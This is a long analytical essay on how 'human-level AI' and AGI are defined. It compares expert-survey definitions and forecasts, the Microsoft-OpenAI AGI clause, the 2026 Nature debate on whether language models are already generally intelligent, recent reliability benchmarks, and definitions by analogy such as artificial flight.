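The score on the employment test is a fraction, so someone has to decide what to count. Counting tasks and counting jobs can give very different answers. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and machines can do 90% of all tasks, scattered at random among the jobs. The share of jobs in which machines can do all ten tasks is

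$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

If machines can do 99% of tasks, the share of jobs they can fully automate is about 90%. In real life the hard tasks probably cluster in certain jobs, which would leave more of the other jobs fully automatable. The last few tasks still matter a great deal when counting whole jobs, and AI researchers have expected them to take a long time. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for. The median forecast gave AI an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and an even chance of reaching 99% within 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points added 25 years.

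Employers normally interview people to find out who can do a job. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay that favours the job market as the standard, argues that interviews would be hopeless for AI. Interviewers ask short questions that need little background, and they assume that someone who answers well can also do the related work, which is a reasonable assumption about people but not about programs. The essay recommends trial projects that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer and depend on a lot of background information.

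### From "most professions" to "every task"

People who survey AI researchers need a definition that fits into a sentence or two. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about "human-level machine intelligence" and let respondents decide what it meant. The median respondent gave it an even chance by 2050. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". The median date for an even chance was around 2040.

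*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept the name HLMI but made the target much harder, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

| Definition | How much work | How well | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | whatever fraction of jobs machines can do | acceptably | not stated |
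| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | most professions | at least as well as a typical human | not stated |
| HLMI in surveys since 2016 | every task | better than human workers | lower than human workers |
| OpenAI's Charter | most economically valuable work | better than humans | not stated |

Researchers in the 2016 survey gave the stricter HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for their version. The wording may explain much of this gap, but the two groups also differed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and such people might expect it early. Another team changed the definition of HLMI again in 2019, so a chart of "HLMI forecasts" since 2012 could easily combine three different definitions. AI Impacts'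 *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of that team's data is not directly comparable because of the change.

### What these definitions leave out

Some of the vaguest words in these definitions are about quantity, such as "most". A system that did all office work and no manual work might do "most economically valuable work" measured by wages but not by hours. The list of valuable work also changes as machines take it over. Farm work employed most people in 1800, and machines now do much of it, but combine harvesters aren't considered human-level AI. Requiring systems to be "highly autonomous" rules out a harvester with a driver, but not a driverless one. A definition can avoid a changing list by fixing the year whose jobs count, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did by asking about the tasks people were paid for when the question was asked.

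In some jobs, such as professional football, being human is an advantage in itself. The later HLMI wording excludes such advantages, but respondents have to judge for themselves how much of a nurse's or a priest's work the exclusion covers. Neither Müller and Bostrom's definition nor OpenAI's addresses the issue. Definitions that refer to jobs, professions or economic value cover unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, only if someone else does the same thing for pay.

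*Beyond the Turing Test* goes further than the surveys and defines human-level performance at a task as the level at which people would no longer be paid to do it. The essay acknowledges that counting displaced workers would be a late and unreliable way to detect this, because employers may distrust an unfamiliar system or still need someone for the rest of the job. Economists also expect employment to fall much less than AI's capabilities might suggest. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for a paper published in March 2026. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. For 2050, the economists' median forecast was 59.2% if AI progresses slowly and 55.0% if it progresses rapidly. A test that requires people to stop working may therefore still be unmet in 2050, even if human-level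 AI exists by then.

### An accidental experiment

The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how much wording can matter even when two questions seem to mean the same thing. In October 2023 the researchers contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those reached. One group of 1,714 answered about HLMI, in the strict "every task" version. Another group of 774 answered about "full automation of labor", which means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so there is little reason to think that one group was more optimistic about AI than the other.

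Each person linked three dates with three probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers. They then averaged the curves:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t),$$

where $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the event by year $t$. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 10% and 50%.

| | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey |
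|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% date can differ from the date a typical respondent would choose. If four people in ten think the event will practically never happen, the average probability reaches 50% only when the other six are, on average, 83% sure it has happened. A large minority of sceptics can therefore push the date back by decades.

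The 69-year gap is in the wrong direction. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. The researchers instead gave full automation a much later date. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

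They do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". For this difference to explain the whole gap, however, respondents would have to be very pessimistic. If they would otherwise have given full automation an 85% chance by 2116, lowering that to 50% would require them to see a 41% chance of a disruption that prevents it for the whole period.

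Another possibility is that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey provides some evidence against this. Respondents had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, and they most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, sport and media (39). Some healthcare work is physical, but respondents mostly weren't thinking of manual trades.

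Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone. Or the examples may explain the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to think of a job that would be even harder to automate. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find "all occupations" more daunting than someone who has only read "every task". The survey cannot separate these explanations, because the two sets of questions differed in all these ways at once. Asking a random group about full automation without the examples would test whether the examples affect the answers.

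The answer format also changed the forecast. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for the years in which HLMI would reach them, while the rest were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they do not know which is more accurate. They acknowledge that framing effects this large make even the averaged answers a poor guide.

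The exact wording is easily lost when these results are repeated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but describes HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words, as the ability to do "most human professions". This wording makes the gap look much more sensible than it was, since one would expect automating all occupations to take longer than automating most of them.

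Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the fourth survey had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates from a different group. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard does not rise as people get better tools.

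The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked separately how likely that was, and experts gave it an 80% chance. If it does happen, their median forecasts were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, which is around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the two dates. The question is also about what panelists will say, which is not quite the same as what AI will be able to do. After readers found an error in how it had presented an earlier question of this type, the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

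Other forecasts from 2026 are much earlier. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him, defines AGI more strictly, as human-level cognition across the full range of abilities. His proposed "Einstein test" would require a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 to derive general relativity. Even so, he expects AGI in two to three years, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

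*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies an employment test to a single profession. By its definition, a "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the forecasters in the group think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

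| Forecast | What the system must do | Physical work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply than workers | not excluded | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | not excluded | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | excluded | 2050, if before 2100 |
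| Metaculus, "general AI" | pass four tests | assemble a model car | November 2030 in mid-2026; April 2030 by December |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | pass four easier tests | none | September 2027 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | the full range of human cognition | not stated | 2028 to 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | the cognitive tasks most people typically do | none | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | replace a company's AI researchers | none | 2027 |

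### How much of the spread comes from the definitions?

One way to isolate the effect of a definition is to compare the same people's forecasts for two definitions. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to pass their two bundles of tests just over three years apart. These gaps are much smaller than the 25 years between the 2018 survey's forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks.

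People forecasting the same thing can still hold different beliefs about when it will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this, so the definition leaves little room for disagreement. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

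Beliefs can also change quickly while a definition stays the same. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The estimate for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027 in late 2025, June 2028 by early 2026 and September 2027 by the middle of that year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows a similar reversal among individual forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did. Lifland and colleagues moved theirs earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

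It would be convenient to divide the spread into so many years for definitions and so many for beliefs, but the two interact. If one definition requires an amount of progress $d$ beyond another, and someone expects progress at a rate $r$, the dates will be

$$\Delta t = \frac{d}{r}$$

years apart. Anyone who expects progress at half the speed will put the same two definitions twice as far apart.

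The forecast of minimal AGI in 2027 is 23 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050 forecast for its version of AGI. Legg's full AGI is probably at least as hard to achieve as the panel's version, ignoring the limit on cost. On his view of progress, the panel's AGI should then arrive by about 2030 to 2033, so the difference in definitions explains at most six of the 23 years. If progress were four times slower, minimal and full AGI would be 12 to 24 years apart, and the difference in definitions could explain most or all of the gap. The institute could find out how much the definitions matter by asking its panel to forecast minimal AGI as well.

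Hassabis's target seems at least as demanding as the panel's in the abilities it requires, yet he expects it about twenty years earlier. A harder target cannot explain an earlier date, so most of the difference must come from beliefs about progress, apart from any time the panel allows for getting the cost down and persuading most of its members.

Recent results favour the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The panel's near-term forecasts also look slow. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Before the survey closed,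 METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. These results are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they are weaker evidence about the last few occupations, which may be hard to automate for reasons that software tests do not reveal.

### When money depends on the definition

From 2019 until 2026, a definition of AGI also had legal consequences. OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's Charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but that is hard to apply when one company gains from saying that AGI has arrived and the other loses.

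In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, although estimating what a system could earn still takes some judgment. The test is also a strange way to detect AGI, because a narrow program that discovered very lucrative drugs might pass, while a fully general system might fail if competitors sold equally good ones and drove the price down to the cost of running them.

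In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology. Its rights to models and products no longer depended on the panel's decision. They ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the experts would decide. The panel has the final say, like the committee in the Metaculus question,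 but its members still need a standard to apply.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

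## Do today's systems already meet these definitions?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes in *Nature* in February, referring to the large language models of the time. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Critics replied within days, and many of their replies concerned the meaning of words. The models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have found new ways to show what they still get wrong.

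### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they look for breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within those domains. They set no exact threshold. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that any threshold would be arbitrary but that people recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even if it is very good at arithmetic.

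Much of Chen and colleagues' argument consists of removing requirements from the definition of general intelligence. They argue that it does not have to be perfect or cover every task, because no individual human would qualify, and that it does not have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They also think industry leaders have confused the issue by asking for things that matter commercially, such as perfect reliability, which nobody expects of a person.

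They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- the Turing-test tier, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert tier, which requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- the superhuman tier, which requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had already reached the expert tier. They saw no good reason to treat machines differently, since people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence and without examining how anyone's brain works.

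Chen and colleagues answer several objections by asking whether the same complaint would disqualify a person. Language models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories too. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Some critics say language models have no inner model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, such as a glass falling on a pillow instead of a stone floor.

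Another objection is that a child can learn a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would reject this, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently something learns. Their dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence", so no experiment will settle it, even one that showed exactly how much data each learner used.

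### General intelligence, AGI and agency

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People adopted the newer term for something beyond ordinary AI and often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Readers told that AGI has arrived may therefore imagine C-3PO, even though the article explicitly sets superintelligence aside.

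Whether today's systems qualify as artificial general intelligence depends on which early meaning of the term one uses. Goertzel's circle contrasted it with narrow AI, and a chatbot that can write a poem and debug a program is general in that sense. Gubrud's earlier definition, which covered industrial and military work, is much more demanding.

Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, found a related problem in the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call insisting on physical skills an anthropocentric bias. They point out that people would regard an alien that communicated only by radio as intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but thinks it would lack AGI under their definition, because humans can control their movements and the alien cannot. Whether he is right depends on whether moving one's body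 counts as a "cognitive" task. This is also a dispute about words, and settling it would not help predict when robots will be able to repair roofs.

The disagreement about agency is partly factual. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals and even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a system to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks this assumes the conclusion. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and he wanted an argument against that view. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a scholarly paper, treats claims about AGI chiefly as a confusion between competence and agency.

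Acting without being asked is easy to arrange, since a timer could prompt a coding agent every morning. Choosing sensible goals and sticking to them for months is much harder, and researchers can test whether a system does so. Some definitions explicitly require autonomy. OpenAI's Charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, so a system that only answers questions would not qualify, however good its answers were.

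*Turing cycles* raises a deeper doubt about whether human-level intelligence is a single thing. The post calls it a grab bag of related abilities, and suggests that the answer to the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. This complicates the tiers, because a mathematics olympiad medal is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. We can assume that a human medallist can count the mugs in a photograph, but we would need to test the machine.

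### Does it matter how the machine does it?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's website. In the longer reply, they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

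Their more recent example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same final ratings as the people. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

This is a real weakness, but it does not show that behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. The researchers found the difference by observing behaviour, including whether the answers matched and how confident they were. The experiment is a good argument for more thorough tests, which Chen and colleagues could accept.

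The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger version of the argument in the comments at Daily Nous. In principle, a look-up table could hold a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could not exist in practice. If messages were 100 characters long and used 30 symbols, there would be

$$30^{100} \approx 10^{148}$$

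possible messages, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large but thinks that its size is irrelevant, because the example shows that good answers are not the same thing as intelligence. He compares judging a machine by its answers to shopping for fruit. A quick glance is normally enough to identify an apple, but not for a shopper who knows that people have been making convincing imitations.

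The look-up table shows that intelligence cannot simply mean producing the right outputs, but not that language models are anything like the table. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. But a functionalist can also reject the table for lacking the right internal organisation. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, objects that human minds and language models are not directly comparable.

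How a system works matters to a forecast mainly as a clue to what it will do next. An employer with a machine that did every job well would have little reason to care whether philosophers called it intelligent, but would care if it worked by a shortcut, because it might then fail as soon as the job changed.

### Are humans general?

The critics so far mostly accept humans as a sensible standard, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) does not. LeCun, a co-author, wanted to replace the term "AGI" with "human-level AI" in 2022 because human intelligence is specialised. The 2026 paper also rejects human level as the goal.

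Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at surviving in the physical world, and that people mistake this for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Walking seems easier than chess, but it is much easier to write a program that plays chess than one that walks. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player of all time, is excellent by human standards but poor compared with the best programs, so on this view humans in general are bad at chess.

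Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, and could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and say it would not support the reply even if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention.

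Limited memory severely restricts how many tasks a learner can represent. If each task requires a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts, the facts can occur in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. There are then $2^{1024}$ possible tasks, one for each way of assigning answers to the combinations. A learner with 1,000 bits of memory can represent at most $2^{1000}$ of them, which is one in $2^{24}$, or about one in 17 million. Real tasks usually involve far more than ten facts.

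The same calculation applies to every finite machine, so no AI system can be general in this sense either. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, and they reject definitions that cover every computable task because no system could meet them. They reject most of the others as inconsistent, because definitions such as Hendrycks and colleagues' describe a human range of abilities and call it "general".

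The charge of inconsistency no longer applies if one drops the word "general", because "AI that matches a well-educated adult" is a coherent target however specialised the adult is. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that words matter when they name a whole field's goal, because believing that humans are general encourages researchers to imitate them. That may be a good reason to choose another research goal, but someone forecasting when machines will be able to do human jobs is interested in the range of human abilities for its own sake.

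As a replacement, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. This definition would be hard to use in a forecast. It still covers every human task, so it is no easier to achieve than strict human-level AI. They also do not define "useful" or say how fast a system must learn to qualify.

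The paper does make one testable claim, that specialised systems will beat general ones built with the same resources. Its main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and, in the paper's view, should not be expected to fold laundry as well. Even if the claim is right, a single general system could be good enough to replace most workers without being the best at any one task.

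### Evidence from late 2026

Mathematics has changed the most since February. Quattrociocchi and colleagues responded to reports that language models had solved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by saying that the models had mainly searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity cannot explain the more recent results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. The original Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is among the most famous problems in mathematics.

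These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat their training data, since nobody had written the proofs before. The proofs may still recombine known techniques, but so do many human proofs. Chen and colleagues placed February's models in the expert tier. Progress on problems this famous is closer to the superhuman tier, at least in mathematics.

Kelly and colleagues contrast the proofs with what the same kinds of system get wrong. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November, has 544 questions that most people should find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

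The researchers wrote a set of original questions and kept only those that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for an advanced model to fail. They grouped each original with three close variants to make a family of four. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times without an error.

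The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family of questions at least once. But when the researchers required consistency, these models passed only 85.8% of families on average. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

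The strict score combines two kinds of failure. If Astra had the same 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would pass only

$$0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$$

of families. It actually passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a small number of families. Astra is less like a careful worker who slips at random than one who is dependable at most things and unreliable at a few.

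Many of those few things involve seeing. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, but Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main types of error as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

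People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores. A fair comparison of consistency would also require people to answer all the variants four times. The questions are also a biased sample of easy tasks, because the researchers chose ones that had tripped up AI. The exam is good evidence that AI has odd weaknesses, but its scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks in general.

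Such weaknesses can disappear quickly, as SimpleBench shows. This benchmark has more than 200 text questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's web page used to say that they outperformed every model, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. A system with a 97% chance of completing each step correctly would get through 25 independent steps without a mistake only 47% of the time. People's errors add up too, but people often notice their mistakes or know which parts of their work to check. One commenter at Daily Nous said that philosophy professors can usually tell which subjects they know less well. If language models are still as overconfident as Quattrociocchi and colleagues found, they will need more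 supervision than a person with the same error rate.

Evidence about paid work is older and less favourable to AI. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that leading models scored below 25% when UC Berkeley researchers tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and AI has improved so quickly on other tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, that they may be a poor guide to its abilities in December.

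Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do, and the cited studies on how much of a job AI can perform date from 2023.

### One system, four verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Huang and Brockman to say AGI had arrived, gets a different verdict depending on the definition.

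| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Reason | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad, strong cognitive abilities, as an individual person has | yes | weaker models had already reached the expert tier | mostly words: whether this should be called AGI |
| Chollet: acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | depends on the set-up, and unproven beyond games | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | both: how well it learns other skills, and what "efficiently" means |
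| OpenAI's Charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | unproven | no published result on OpenAI's own test of professional tasks | mostly facts: how well it does the work |
| HLMI since 2016: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | no | the tasks include all manual work | little |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to the software around the model. Whether that software counts as part of "the system" is a matter of definition and doesn't affect how well the combination performs.

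EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable tasks. A score would help in judging whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, but even a very high one would not show whether it can handle a job that lasts for months, which could only be tested by giving it such a job.

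## Can human-level AI be defined by analogy, as the successor to something known?

Astra gets different verdicts because each definition has its own tasks and pass mark. A definition by analogy starts with two familiar things and the relation between them, and defines its target as whatever has the same relation to a third thing, without needing tasks or a pass mark.

### How an analogy picks out its target

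Psychologists used to study analogy with puzzles such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?". People tended to answer "fox", as Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy*, because a fox compares with a wolf much as a donkey compares with a horse. But "coyote" is just as good an answer if the relation is "can interbreed with". In general, a definition by analogy asks for the $x$ that satisfies

$$R(A, B) \quad \text{and} \quad R(C, x),$$

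where $A$ and $B$ are the horse and donkey, $C$ is the wolf and $R$ is the relation. Anyone who offers such a definition has to supply $A$, $B$, $C$ and $R$, and $R$ has to be narrow enough that only one kind of thing fits. In definitions of AI, the vague part is usually $R$, which may be no more than "comparable to".

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) explains which features people carry over when they hear an analogy. She distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect things (planets revolve around the sun). An analogy keeps relations and drops attributes. "The atom is like the solar system" means that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

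People don't keep every relation, however. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass belongs to a connected system of facts about forces and orbits. If a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, but cooling the sun without changing its mass wouldn't affect the orbits. Gentner calls this preference for connected facts "systematicity".

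The theory describes how people understand analogies, and people who know different things about the base may carry over different facts. Someone who defines AI by analogy should therefore say which facts they mean to carry over. Any other facts readers carry over are guesses, because an inference from an analogy can be false. Calling AI the next industrial revolution doesn't show that it will eventually raise wages, even though the last one did.

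### Flight without feathers

The best-known analogy for AI is artificial flight. Hayes and Ford point out that people a few centuries ago could have defined artificial flight as making a machine that flies like a bird. Inventors tried beaks and flapping wings, and someone patented a feathered flying suit. Imitating birds was a sensible way to start, because they were the only example and nobody knew which of their features mattered.

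Engineers made progress on flight when they stopped imitating birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, the ratio of power to weight, and each kind of stability and control as separate problems. Experiments with machines led to the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, and people recognised one in a gull's wing only afterwards. As Hayes and Ford put it, "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight". Aircraft now fly at three times the speed of sound but cannot land on a branch.

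Aircraft share with birds the ability to stay up and steer, but they need not share feathers, flapping or size. The date of artificial flight still depends on how one states the comparison. Balloons first carried people in 1783, and the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. If a forecaster in 1700 had predicted "human flight" without saying whether balloons counted, the prediction would have been ambiguous by 120 years.

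The analogy with flight is also of limited help in defining human-level AI. Anyone can see whether a machine is in the air, but there is no equally obvious sign that a machine is thinking well enough. Hayes and Ford suggest that computer science can supply principles that apply to both natural and artificial thinking, as aerodynamics does for flight. Such principles might help people build AI, but they don't determine how well a machine must think to count as human-level. Hayes and Ford also expected the meaning of "cognitive" to change as the science advanced.

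### Rivalling the brain

Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI combines attributes and relations. It requires a system to rival the brain in complexity and speed, which are attributes in Gentner's sense, so this part is more like a comparison of size than an analogy. It also requires the system to take over from human intelligence in industry and war. This requirement carries over a relation, because the machine must have the same role in a factory or an army that human intelligence has now. The definition leaves open the machine's materials, its design and whether it is conscious.

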